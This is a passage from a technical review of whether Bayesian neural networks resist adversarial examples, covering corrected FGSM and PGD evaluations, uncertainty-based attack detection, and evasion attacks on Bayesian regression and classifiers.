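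Rounding and cancellation are easy to confuse because both make the average gradient vanish. Cancellation requires networks whose gradients point in opposite directions, whereas rounding makes each network's own gradient vanish. Carbone and colleagues found sizeable gradients in single sampled networks, so rounding can't explain everything they measured. With either effect, there can still be a misclassified image close to the original, and the corrected attacks found one for almost every digit.

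Rounding may also have affected a larger experiment in the same paper. Across more than 1,000 networks, Carbone and colleagues found that HMC networks with higher accuracy changed their predictions less under FGSM, while ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. They presented this as support for the theorem. However, if more accurate networks also had larger logits, more of their gradients would have rounded to zero. FGSM would then have left more images unchanged, so the networks' predictions would have changed less. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. The experiment also used different perturbation limits for HMC, variational inference and ordinary training, so it can't show which is most robust.

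### The same errors in other papers

Feng and colleagues also re-examined a training penalty that Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make BNNs more robust. The evaluation code computed each gradient from one randomly chosen network instead of the average. Its PGD steps were also thousands of times larger than the perturbation limit, so every step moved each pixel to one edge of the permitted range. With perturbations limited to 0.16 per pixel, correcting the code lowered robust accuracy from 44.2 to 24.0 per cent under FGSM and from 11.4 to 4.2 per cent under PGD. Because the limit was held fixed, this comparison gives a cleaner estimate of how much such errors can inflate robust accuracy, though for a different network.

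Feng and colleagues say that Wicker and colleagues' code for their work on certified robustness also applied softmax twice and averaged the gradients. An HMC network tested with that code had a robust accuracy of 40 per cent on FashionMNIST, where Feng and colleagues would expect about 6 per cent after corrections. Wicker and colleagues' PGD results for adversarially trained networks may therefore be too high as well. Their certified accuracies are unaffected, because interval bounds do not depend on finding a good attack.

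Two other papers from 2021 claimed that variational BNNs were more robust than ordinary networks, though one reported only a marginal gain. Neither paper came with code, so Feng and colleagues could not check the claims. Arno Blaas had already compared an HMC network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST in a 2021 doctoral thesis and found no difference in robustness.

### New networks and corrected attacks

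Correcting old code shows only that particular networks were vulnerable, so Feng and colleagues trained new ones with four methods: HMC, variational inference with independent Gaussians, function-space variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They trained a small convolutional network with all four methods and the larger ResNet-18 with all but HMC.

The attacker had white-box access. Each attack step followed the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, estimated from 10 posterior samples, and PGD took 40 steps. The final prediction averaged 100 samples. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on FashionMNIST and 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10, the standard limits in research on adversarial examples.

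The table gives the accuracies of the small convolutional network.

| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, FGSM | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | 92.33% | 32.79% | 6.73% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 93.04% | 18.45% | 5.37% |
| Variational inference | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 92.58% | 13.95% | 5.50% |
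| Function-space variational inference | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 92.58% | 23.93% | 5.45% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 92.27% | 34.73% | 8.02% |

Under PGD, every network scored below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The ordinary network scored higher than all the Bayesian ones, by at most 0.6 points on MNIST and 2.7 points on FashionMNIST, but Feng and colleagues do not consider these gaps significant. On CIFAR-10, the three kinds of Bayesian ResNet-18 scored 93 to 95 per cent on clean images and 4 to 6 per cent under PGD.

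Testing with FGSM alone would have been misleading. On MNIST, function-space variational inference kept 41.94 per cent accuracy under FGSM and standard variational inference kept 2.60 per cent, but both fell below 1 per cent under PGD. The difference under FGSM reflected how well a single step worked against each method, and it disappeared when the attacker could adjust the input over several steps.

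The attacks worked even though each step used only a tenth as many samples as the final prediction, so an attacker evidently does not need to know the average precisely. The outcome also does not depend on limiting the change per pixel, since Arce and colleagues' undefended BNN also failed under PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change.

### How far the HMC result reaches

The HMC result matters most, because a failure of variational inference or dropout could come from the approximation. But Feng and colleagues ran HMC only on a network with 100,000 parameters by their count. They leave open whether a larger network sampled with HMC would be more robust.

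The paper's appendix describes a sampling run on 10,000 MNIST images that discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 steps of size 0.001 for each sample. It gives an accuracy of about 96 per cent, but the main results list 99.26 per cent, so the main results may come from different settings.

The sampler would move slowly with the settings in the appendix. If each parameter's momentum has a variance of one, a common choice, a parameter that the data don't constrain would move by about 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 per sample, in a random direction each time. After 200 samples it would typically be about 0.02 × √200, or 0.28, from where it started. If its prior had a standard deviation of one, the run would cover only part of the range that the true posterior allows, so the networks in the average could be more alike than they should be.

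This does not support the original claim, because Carbone and colleagues' own HMC networks also failed under the corrected attacks. But it means that neither experiment rules out robustness in an exact average. It is hard to predict whether a better sample of the posterior would help, because wider variation along undetermined directions can also lower accuracy, as it did on corrupted images.

### Smaller perturbations

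A limit of 0.3 is large enough to turn a black background dark grey and white strokes light grey, but a difference of at least 0.4 remains between them, so a person can still read the digit. At 0.5 an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could succeed. Feng and colleagues chose the standard limits partly because ordinary networks fail almost completely at them. A test at these limits can refute a claim of strong robustness, but it can't detect a modest advantage, because every undefended network scores close to zero.

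In a revised version of their preprint, Bortolussi and colleagues report such an advantage at smaller limits of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST. They attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, using 15 steps of PGD and 50 posterior samples.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, clean | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
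| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

These figures are more plausible than the 2020 ones because they include an ordinary network as a baseline and PGD now does more damage than FGSM throughout. HMC's lead of 53 points on MNIST is also too large to dismiss just because similar networks fail at 0.3.

But the attack still follows the average of the sampled networks' loss gradients, not the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, which may favour the Bayesian networks. For an ordinary network the two gradients are the same, so it faces the stronger attack. The HMC network is also 7 points less accurate on clean digits. It may have learned a smoother function, which would make it less sensitive to small input changes even without averaging. Blaas and Roberts (2021) found this trade-off in variational BNNs, where a narrower prior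 made a network more robust but less able to fit the data. A fairer test would attack the loss of the averaged prediction and compare HMC with an ordinary network regularised enough to match its clean accuracy.

Feng and colleagues did test smaller limits, varying the prior variance, learning rate, weight decay and length of training. Robust accuracy at these limits depended heavily on those choices and on the random seed, so it is risky to draw conclusions from one network per method, as in the table above. Feng and colleagues plot the highest and lowest values for each method and report no marked advantage for BNNs. They did not re-run Bortolussi and colleagues' experiment, however, so the HMC result at 0.1 remains less settled than the failure at 0.3.

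Feng and colleagues say they do not dispute the vanishing-gradient theorem, but they object that it does not seem to explain what happens in real networks. Carbone and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Bortolussi and colleagues still claim robustness in the journal version of their paper, which the journal accepted before the critique appeared.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

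More recent comparisons have not resolved the question at smaller perturbation limits. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares a BNN, an ensemble, an ordinary convolutional network and a random-set network, which assigns probabilities to sets of classes. On MNIST, the BNN was the most accurate under weak FGSM attacks, but its accuracy dropped sharply as the limit grew. The random-set network's accuracy stayed much the same at larger limits. The paper counts this as robustness, but under Feng and colleagues' guidelines it is a reason to check for uninformative gradients, since a large enough perturbation should break any classifier.

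The PGD test in *Epistemic Deep Learning* took ten steps of 1/255, so no pixel could change by more than 10/255, or 0.039, even if the nominal limit was higher. That is slightly more than the standard limit on CIFAR-10 but only about an eighth of the standard limit on MNIST.

*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) tests larger architectures by adding a Bayesian output stage to existing image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attacker computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on a separate ResNet-18 and applied them to the Bayesian models. Vision transformers lost the least accuracy, about 18 per cent, and a ResNet lost the most. Perturbations often transfer best between similar architectures, so this ordering may reflect the choice of ResNet-18 as the source more than any difference in robustness.

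Such transfer attacks are realistic when an attacker can't see the model, and Feng and colleagues had called them an open question for BNNs. But they are a weaker test of averaging than attacks on the averaged prediction, because a transformer that withstands perturbations computed on a ResNet may still fail against perturbations computed on its own posterior.

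## Tests of the uncertainty estimate under attack

A BNN that misclassifies attacked images could still be useful if its uncertainty about them also rose, because selective prediction would then reject them. Researchers proposed this in 2017, three years before Carbone and colleagues reported robust labels. Whether it works depends largely on how far an attacker pushes an input past the point where the label changes.

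### How uncertainty changes during an attack

Suppose models A and B have equal posterior weights, and an attacker can increase a feature s that is zero in the original input. The log-odds of the true class are 4 − s under A and 4 − 2s under B. The table gives entropy and disagreement in nats.

| s | True class under A | True class under B | Averaged probability | Total entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
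| 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.425 | 0.682 | 0.208 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.0003 | 0.060 | 0.226 | 0.042 |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 0.006 |

At s = 3 the averaged label is already wrong, but the entropy is close to its maximum of 0.693, so almost any threshold would detect the attack. At s = 8 both models assign high probability to the same wrong class. The entropy is lower than it was for the original input, so a threshold that accepts the original also accepts the altered version.

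Measuring disagreement instead of total entropy does not solve the problem, because disagreement is one part of the entropy and can't exceed it. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that attacks lower the entropy as a side effect. Raising the probability of one class lowers the total probability of the others, so a strong attack on the label also leaves both measures of uncertainty low.

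In the earlier example with log-odds of 3 + s and 3 − s, the disagreement kept growing because the attack moved the two networks in opposite directions. Detection therefore works only if no permitted change moves nearly all the plausible networks towards the same wrong answer, a requirement almost as strict as labelling the input correctly. Feng and colleagues cite Florian Tramèr's result that a good enough detector could be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion needs an impractical amount of computation. They conclude that claims of detection deserve as much scrutiny as claims of robust accuracy.

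### Detectors based on dropout

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built an early detector of this kind. They ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and measured the variance of the predictions. They also estimated how close the image's internal features lay to those of training images with the predicted label, and combined the two measures with a logistic regression. The detector rated a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean or noisy one 92.6 per cent of the time on handwritten digits and 85.5 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

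Their own measurements already showed the rise and fall in uncertainty. They used two versions of the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. When the attack stopped as soon as the label changed, the variance was higher than for the original image in 99.2 per cent of cases on MNIST and 83.4 per cent on CIFAR-10. When the attack continued well beyond that point, these shares fell to 60.7 and 4.0 per cent. The combined detector still recognised the longer attack on CIFAR-10, presumably because the other measure, closeness to the training images, fell in 98.8 per cent of cases. But that measure does not involve averaging over models, and the logistic regression had been trained on examples of the same attacks.

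Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, reported that uncertainty increased with the strength of the attack, and proposed using it to detect attacks. They also found that uncertainty responded similarly to random noise, so a high value could not distinguish an attacked image from a noisy one. According to Feng and colleagues, Rawat and colleagues tested only FGSM on MNIST.

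Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten proposed detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Many failed even when the attacker did not know about the detector. For the others, they chose a loss function suited to each detector, so that the attack would both change the label and evade detection. They report breaking all ten. Feng and colleagues count the dropout detector among the failures, while Smith and Gal describe it as a partial exception.

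Smith and Gal thought that earlier detectors had often used the wrong measure, entropy, which is also high for a harmless but ambiguous image, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. To compare entropy with mutual information, they blended pairs of digits in two ways. Mixing the pixels gave unnatural images, for which both measures rose. Mixing the digits' compressed codes in an autoencoder gave natural-looking but ambiguous digits, for which entropy rose but mutual information hardly changed. Mutual information therefore seemed the better sign that an image did not resemble the training data.

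They then attacked a dropout network that distinguished cats from dogs. Under the weaker setting of the basic iterative method, which changed the label 90 per cent of the time, a random attacked image had higher mutual information than a random unattacked one in 73 per cent of comparisons. Entropy was higher for the attacked image in only 7 per cent of comparisons, so the network was usually more confident about attacked images than unattacked ones. A detector could therefore flag unusually confident predictions, but an attacker who knew this could stop the attack earlier.

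The result for mutual information depended on errors in the code. Besides applying softmax twice, the code clipped the noisy comparison images incorrectly, which removed most of their content and made their mutual information so low that the attacked images looked uncertain by comparison. It also left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so properties of each batch could reveal which kind of image it contained. After Feng and colleagues corrected these errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy, and mutual information did no better than entropy. They also designed a stronger attack, which first targeted the network with dropout switched off and then lowered the uncertainty of the dropout version. This attack reduced accuracy to 2 per cent and made the detector reject clean images before attacked ones.

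Smith and Gal, who did not claim that dropout was a convincing defence, blamed its weakness on its crude approximation of the posterior. They found that an ensemble of dropout networks had fewer "holes", which are regions far from the data where the model is still confident. Their explanation implies that a more accurate posterior would make adversarial inputs easier to detect.

### Low uncertainty as part of the attack

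Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, required the attacker to keep uncertainty low. They looked for the shortest change δ to an input x that satisfied two conditions:

confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The attack targeted a Gaussian process classifier because its uncertainty varies smoothly with the input, which makes the optimisation easier. It always succeeded on five two-class problems, including 1 against 9 and spam against ordinary email, although the classifier's confidence in the wrong class often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. The condition on uncertainty hardly changed the length of the perturbation δ in these problems.

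Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to a BNN that had played no part in the attack. It misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. For comparison, they also tested inputs from a strong attack computed on an ordinary neural network. These fooled the BNN less often, and its uncertainty was generally high when they did. The Gaussian process and the BNN evidently had similar weaknesses, so an attacker may not need access to the particular posterior. But the Gaussian process had learned from only 750 examples per task, and the tasks had only two classes, which helps the attacker because all models that misclassify an input must choose the same wrong class.

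### Average selective accuracy

Feng and colleagues ran a larger test on the networks whose labels they had already attacked. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked. The system ranked the images by total entropy and rejected the most uncertain 0 per cent, then 1 per cent, and so on up to 99 per cent. Average selective accuracy is the mean of the 100 accuracies on the remaining images.

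If every clean image is classified correctly and every attacked one wrongly, random rejection scores 50 per cent. Feng and colleagues put the worst possible score at 12.5 per cent, for a system that rejects all the clean images first, and the best at 87.5 per cent. These limits assume that accuracy changes linearly as images are rejected, but the number of remaining images also shrinks. For example, if a system rejects 25 of the 50 clean images in a set of 100, it is right on 25 of the remaining 75, or 33 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent that the linear assumption gives. The true limits are closer to 15 and 85 per cent.

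The strongest attack, PGD+, has two stages of 40 steps. The attacker first raises the loss of the averaged prediction, using the network's own original answer as the label, and then lowers the entropy while staying within the same distance of the original image. The order matters because lowering the entropy on a clean image first would only make the network more confident of the right answer. Once the prediction is wrong, lowering the entropy usually strengthens the error. The table gives average selective accuracy for the small convolutional network.

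| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.67% | 63.16% | 60.16% | 47.73% | 41.30% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.33% | 24.58% | 27.33% | 31.92% | 28.89% |
| Variational inference | 74.98% | 35.28% | 20.28% | 30.68% | 24.92% |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.53% | 38.79% | 17.52% | 30.94% | 24.17% |

On MNIST, all four detectors still worked fairly well under FGSM. The three approximate methods did worse than random rejection under PGD, which targets only the label. PGD+, which also targets the entropy, made variational inference and its function-space version perform much worse. On CIFAR-10 with the larger ResNet-18, the three approximate methods scored about 20 per cent under PGD+.

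The HMC results don't fit well with Feng and colleagues' summary that all methods fail under attack and come close to the minimum. HMC scored 60.16 per cent on MNIST, better than random rejection, so its entropy still revealed many of the attacked digits. On FashionMNIST it did worse than random, but much better than the approximate methods. Feng and colleagues say in their discussion that HMC was more robust by this measure. Bortolussi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bekasov and Murray in which adversarial examples also tended to have high uncertainty under HMC, though that experiment used simplified synthetic data.

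HMC's advantage may come from better inference, as Smith and Gal would have expected, but the attack may also have been weaker against HMC. The second stage lowered HMC's MNIST score by only 3 points, compared with 21 for function-space variational inference. The attack used ten posterior samples per step, which was enough to cause misclassification but may be too few to remove the uncertainty of a more varied set of networks.

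HMC's remaining uncertainty also seems to have had little to do with the true label. On MNIST under PGD+, the average loss on accepted images was 4.45 nats, nearly twice that of a uniform guess. About 40 per cent of the accepted images were misclassified on average, so the loss per misclassified image was roughly 11 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.00002 for the true digit. If this rough calculation is right, the sampled networks mostly gave the correct digit almost no probability on these images and differed in which wrong digit they predicted. A system can still use that disagreement to reject an image. PGD+ does not choose a target digit in advance, however, and an attack that steered all the networks towards one chosen digit might remove the disagreement.

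The results also include no score for an ordinary network, whose single prediction has an entropy too, so they do not show whether any of the Bayesian detectors improved on it. They also omit mutual information with HMC. Feng and colleagues chose total entropy because mutual information had no advantage in the corrected cats-and-dogs test, but that test used dropout. Mutual information might do better with HMC, where the networks differ more.

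### Clothing that passes for digits

People also use a BNN's uncertainty to recognise inputs that belong to none of its classes. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving networks trained on digits an equal mix of digit and clothing images. Any answer to a clothing image counts as wrong, so the system should reject the clothing images before the digits. The attacker altered only the clothing images, to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions on them.

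| Method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 83.92% | 61.02% | 47.16% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.88% | 55.22% | 20.01% |
| Variational inference | 83.92% | 48.21% | 18.03% |
| Function-space variational inference | 84.10% | 60.00% | 15.45% |

Without an attack, all four methods came close to the best possible score. Under PGD, function-space variational inference rejected nearly all the genuine digits before the clothing, which put it close to the worst possible score. HMC scored slightly below random rejection. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to reject house numbers, all three approximate methods scored about 15 per cent, so the ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

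This attack is easier in one respect than an attack on a digit's label, because it can succeed with any digit, as long as the sampled networks all assign the same one to the image of a shirt.

### Steering the whole prediction

PGD+ is a practical recipe without a single objective. The two attacks in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, by Arce and colleagues, each minimise one. To steer an expectation, the attacker picks a function g of the answer and a target value G*, then looks within the permitted distance for the input x′ that minimises

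‖μ(x′) − G*‖², where μ(x′) = E[g(x′, y)] under the posterior predictive distribution

Choosing g(x′, y) = y targets the predicted mean, and other choices target an expected profit or the probability of an event. The gradient of this objective is 2(μ(x′) − G*) times the gradient of μ, which is

E_w E_y[ ∇g(x′, y) + g(x′, y) ∇ log p(y | x′, w) ]

The first term is the direct effect of the input on g, and the second is its effect on which answers are likely. The attacker can estimate both from posterior samples, without a formula for the posterior. The attacker uses separate samples to estimate μ and its gradient, because the two are multiplied together and shared sampling errors would bias the product.

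The distribution attack instead minimises the divergence from a desired distribution π_A:

KL(π_A ‖ p(y | x′, D))

For a classifier, π_A could put all its probability on one wrong class. The objective is then −log of the averaged probability of that class, so minimising it makes the model predict the wrong label with low uncertainty. The gradient contains a ratio of two averages over the posterior, and estimating this ratio from a few samples introduces bias. Arce and colleagues correct this by writing the gradient as a sum of the changes in the estimate as the number of samples repeatedly doubles. They compute a few of these changes, chosen at random, and divide each by its probability of selection, which gives the right gradient on average without an infinite number of samples.

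### Houses, wine and letters

The simplest models attacked were Bayesian linear regressions on real data. Arce and colleagues tried to move each prediction to twice the average value in the training data. The table gives the typical distance between the prediction and that target for input changes of different Euclidean lengths.

| Data | No attack | Length 0.2 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 |
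| White wine ratings | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 |
| Heating load of buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 |

For the house prices, the change of length 0.2 also raised the model's typical error from 0.80 to 2.31. This increase has little to do with averaging over models. The predicted mean is xᵀμ, where μ is the posterior mean of the coefficients, so the prediction of an ordinary regression with coefficients μ would have moved by the same amount. The best attack changes x in the direction of μ, and a change of length ε moves the prediction by up to ε‖μ‖.

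Uncertainty was harder to manipulate in linear regression. In a simulation, the attacker tried to quadruple the predicted variance without changing the mean. Arce and colleagues reduced the training data to ten observations because they expected the attack to fail with 1,000 independent ones, where almost all of the variance would be noise that changing the input cannot affect. With ten observations, the attack moved inputs away from the training data, where uncertainty about the coefficients contributes more to the variance. For an input among the training data, even a change of length 1 did not reach the target.

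In the wine case, a winery reports slightly altered chemical measurements to a rating agency. The agency predicts quality with a BNN that has 11 inputs and one hidden layer of three neurons, about 40 parameters. Arce and colleagues sampled its posterior with a version of HMC, which should be fairly accurate for such a small network. A bottle's value rises steeply with its quality. With unaltered measurements the expected profit was about 1.4, and a change of length 0.5 was enough to raise it to the winery's target of 3. A single-step attack needed a larger change and was less stable.

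The winery then tried to double the predicted quality and quadruple its variance. With a change of length 0.7, the probability of a quality score above 7.5 rose from almost zero to more than 0.9. The variance rose too, but this gave the agency little protection because most of the wider distribution now lay above 7.5.

For classification, Arce and colleagues trained a BNN on MNIST and tested whether its entropy could separate digits from notMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. It did so fairly well before the attack. They then raised the entropy of the digits by steering predictions towards equal probabilities, and lowered the entropy of the letters by steering predictions towards a single class. With perturbations of length 0.5, the BNN became so uncertain about the digits that entropy was almost useless for telling them apart from letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation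 of that length spread evenly over the image changes each pixel by less than 0.02.

Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, though at the same length it nearly removed the difference between the two sets. An average is confident only if almost all the heavily weighted networks choose the same class, but it can become uncertain when only some of them change their answer. With ten equally weighted networks that are each certain, changing five produces an even split, while an average of 0.9 requires nine to agree. This asymmetry is some evidence that averaging makes false confidence harder to produce. However, a single ordinary network may show the same asymmetry, since moving a digit to the boundary between two classes is enough to make it uncertain.

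The network had only two hidden layers of ten neurons and used variational inference, so the sizes of these changes may differ for larger networks or more accurate posteriors. The results agree with those for the larger networks that Feng and colleagues attacked, but neither experiment used a large network with an accurate posterior.

### Attackers with partial knowledge

These attackers knew the model and could sample from its posterior. Arce and colleagues repeated the wine attack, again with changes of length 0.5, but gave the attacker less information. An attacker who had the data but used a different network architecture did almost as well as one with full knowledge. The expected profit ended 0.73 from the target of 3 when the attacker had only a third of the training data, and 0.43 away when the attacker had only the seven most informative of the 11 measurements.

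When the attacker could change only the seven least informative measurements, the remaining distance was 1.36, down from about 1.6 before any attack. The winery had therefore gained little, although Arce and colleagues call this attack reasonably effective. The distribution attack also lost much of its effect only when the attacker was limited to these seven measurements.

Secrecy mattered more in the simulated linear regression. An attacker with a different prior and a different sample of data could still shift the mean about as well as before for changes up to a length of 0.3, but every attack on the variance failed, however large the change. One likely reason is that the variance depends on which directions the defender's data left poorly determined, and these differ between samples. Arce and colleagues suggest secrecy as a partial defence.

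An attacker who is unsure about the defender's model can also use model averaging. Arce and colleagues propose that the attacker list several candidate models, give each a prior probability and attack their averaged prediction. If the attacker can query the real system, they can use its answers to update these probabilities, and a more accurate picture of the defender's model then improves the attack.

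### Harm in both directions

A falsely confident uncertainty estimate can be worse than none, because people who trust the estimate check confident answers less often. For example, a medical system could give a confident diagnosis for an image of the wrong organ, and a doctor might never see it.

Needless rejections cause delays and extra work, which increase with the number of altered inputs. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises uncertainty on correctly classified images and lowers it on misclassified ones. The predicted labels stay the same, so a test of robust accuracy would not detect the attack. The attack requires the true labels, which an attacker may not have.

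The two kinds of harm can also occur together if the system rejects a fixed share of its inputs. In Feng and colleagues' test, altering the clothing images to lower their entropy would move the untouched digits up the entropy ranking, so the system would accept clothing and reject digits in its place. With a fixed entropy threshold, the same attack would let the clothing through but would not affect the digits.

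A limited supply of reviewers has the same effect. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day and sends the 100 with the highest entropy to people. An attacker who makes the system extremely uncertain about 100 harmless images takes every review slot, and the system answers the genuinely doubtful images itself. Raising uncertainty, which was the easier attack in the digit experiments, can therefore also cause unchecked wrong answers on images the attacker never touched.

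## Whether the failures of averaging explain the success of attacks

Averages over the posterior can go badly wrong on inputs unlike the training data, and attackers can fool BNNs with small changes to an image. The averaging failures could explain the attacks' success in two ways. Averaging might cause the vulnerability, in which case a single regularised network would have withstood the same attacks. Or averaging might fail to add the protection people expected from it, in which case the single network would fail too, but an average with a better prior would not.

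### The case for a link

An evasion attacker can move an input in directions that never varied in the training data. Along those directions the posterior is the same as the prior, and Izmailov and colleagues found that even random noise in them hurt the Bayesian model average far more than the MAP solution. An attacker who chose the changes deliberately should be able to do at least as much damage.

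They also suggest that an average gets worse when it includes networks that ordinary training would not choose. They plotted the loss of a large image classifier around its trained solution and added Gaussian noise to the images. The noise affected the trained solution less than it affected random points from the same region.

The random attack that Carbone and colleagues tried, which did not depend on their faulty gradients, gives mixed support for this explanation. On MNIST, it lowered the HMC network's accuracy by about 10 points but left variational inference at 95.6 per cent, as one would expect if accurate sampling exposes the undetermined parameters. On FashionMNIST, variational inference lost more accuracy than HMC, falling from about 92 to 74.4 per cent while HMC fell from about 89 to 81.2 per cent.

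### How far a permitted change reaches

Suppose k pixels are black in every training image and the attacker raises each of them by e. In a fully connected network, the input to a first-layer neuron shifts by e(w₁ + … + w_k). The parameters wᵢ are independent draws from the prior N(0, α²), so across the networks in the average the shift has a standard deviation of

e√k · α

MNIST has about 67 such pixels. At the standard limit of e = 0.3, the shift is 0.3 × √67, or about 2.5 times the prior's standard deviation. The exact count matters little, since 50 pixels would give 2.1 and 100 would give 3.0.

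The digit's pixel values have a Euclidean length of about 9, so if all the first-layer parameters followed the prior, the digit would give a neuron an input with a standard deviation of about 9α. Brightening the black pixels raises this to about 9.3α, because the variances add. The average output after the ReLU grows in proportion, by 3 or 4 per cent. That is enough to change a prediction near a class boundary, but probably not most confident ones.

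An attacker can also use other directions in which the images hardly vary. A change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels has a length of 8.4. If all of it lay in undetermined directions, the average output would rise by about 35 per cent. The true reach of an attack therefore lies somewhere between a slight disturbance and one nearly as large as the digit. (Izmailov and colleagues rescale the pixels before training, which roughly triples the reach but also triples the length of the digit, so the comparison hardly changes.)

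### What the attacker gains by choosing a pattern

An attacker who knows the parameters of a single network can do much better than brighten every black pixel. Brightening only the pixels with positive parameters, about half of the 67, moves a neuron's input by about 8α (0.3 × 67 × 0.4α), always in the intended direction.

Averaging removes most of this advantage. A pixel with a positive parameter in one sampled network is equally likely to have a positive or negative one in the next. When the input to the neuron is averaged across 100 independent networks, the best choice of pixels moves the mean by only about 0.8α, and across the whole posterior no choice of pixels moves it.

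If a change to the black pixels has length ℓ, every first-layer neuron receives an independent random shift with standard deviation ℓα, whatever the pattern of the change. The exact averaged prediction therefore depends on the change only through its length. A deliberate change to these pixels does the same damage as a random one of the same length, however much the attacker knows about the posterior.

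A comparison with random noise considerably weakens the case that the failures of averaging explain the success of attacks. If undetermined parameters explained why attacks on an accurate average succeed, random changes of the same size should succeed nearly as often. Feng and colleagues tested HMC on a mix of clean MNIST digits and digits with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 at each pixel, a perturbation about as long as the largest permitted attack. Average selective accuracy was 99.95 per cent, against 99.98 per cent on clean digits alone. This measure averages over rejection rates, so it can be high despite some errors, but even if the system always rejected its errors first, it misclassified at most about 3 per cent of the images in the mix. PGD at the same limit left less than 1 per cent of the digits correctly classified.

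There are two reservations about this test. It used a convolutional network, in which always-black pixels do not by themselves leave parameters undetermined. Its HMC run was also short, so the sampled networks may have been too alike. Feng and colleagues took 20 steps per sample, whereas Izmailov and colleagues took about 10,000 small steps and chose a trajectory length that would give a parameter following its Gaussian prior a completely fresh value each time. If Feng and colleagues' networks had similar values for such parameters, their effects would not have cancelled, and PGD could have exploited them almost as it would in a single network. The fault would then lie in the sampling rather than in exact averaging.

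### How attacks compare in size with ordinary corruption

Izmailov and colleagues remark that work on adversarial robustness generally involves much smaller changes than covariate shift. This is clearly right for CIFAR-10, where a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of at most 1.7, while a typical image has a length of about 30.

For MNIST it is only partly right. The table puts the corruptions on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The conversion uses 0.31 as the overall standard deviation of the pixels and assumes that Izmailov and colleagues measured the noise after rescaling. For fog and brightness, the table includes only the average shift in intensity.

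| Change to an MNIST image | Change per pixel | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| 67 black pixels raised by 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Fog | 0.27 | 7.7 |
| Largest standard attack | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Brightness | 0.44 | 12 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.92 | 26 |

The Gaussian noise that badly damaged the average was about three times as long as the largest standard attack. But fog reduced one convolutional BNN's accuracy to chance, and its mean shift in brightness would fit within the attack limit. An attacker might succeed by brightening the whole image, without using gradients. Feng and colleagues' noise test would not reveal this weakness, because their noise raised and lowered pixels equally often. Fog also reduces contrast, however, so brightening alone may not explain the drop in accuracy.

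### Networks that do not average

Networks can evidently be vulnerable without averaging. Under PGD at the standard limits, an ordinary network did about as badly as Bayesian networks with the same architecture. This is the main evidence against attributing the success of attacks to averaging.

Ordinary networks can be weak in the same directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that standard gradient training on data from a linear subspace leaves a network with large gradients perpendicular to that subspace. A single small change in such a direction can fool the network on many inputs. Each training step changes a first-layer neuron's parameters by a combination of training inputs, so without a penalty, their components perpendicular to the data keep their random starting values. HMC instead draws those components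 from the prior. The training data don't determine them in either case, but only the single network has one fixed set of values for an attacker to exploit.

Monte Carlo dropout also failed, although it mostly escapes the covariate-shift problem because it stays close to a MAP solution. Mean-field variational inference is a less useful comparison because it reproduces the prior for the parameters of always-black pixels. However, MAP training is robust in undetermined directions because a penalty shrinks the parameters there, and the dropout network may have lacked one. Feng and colleagues list no weight decay and a prior precision of only 0.0001 for their small dropout network on MNIST, whereas Izmailov and colleagues' usual Gaussian prior had a precision of 100. If the two figures are on the same scale, the dropout network had almost no penalty, and its undetermined parameters would have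 stayed near their starting values.

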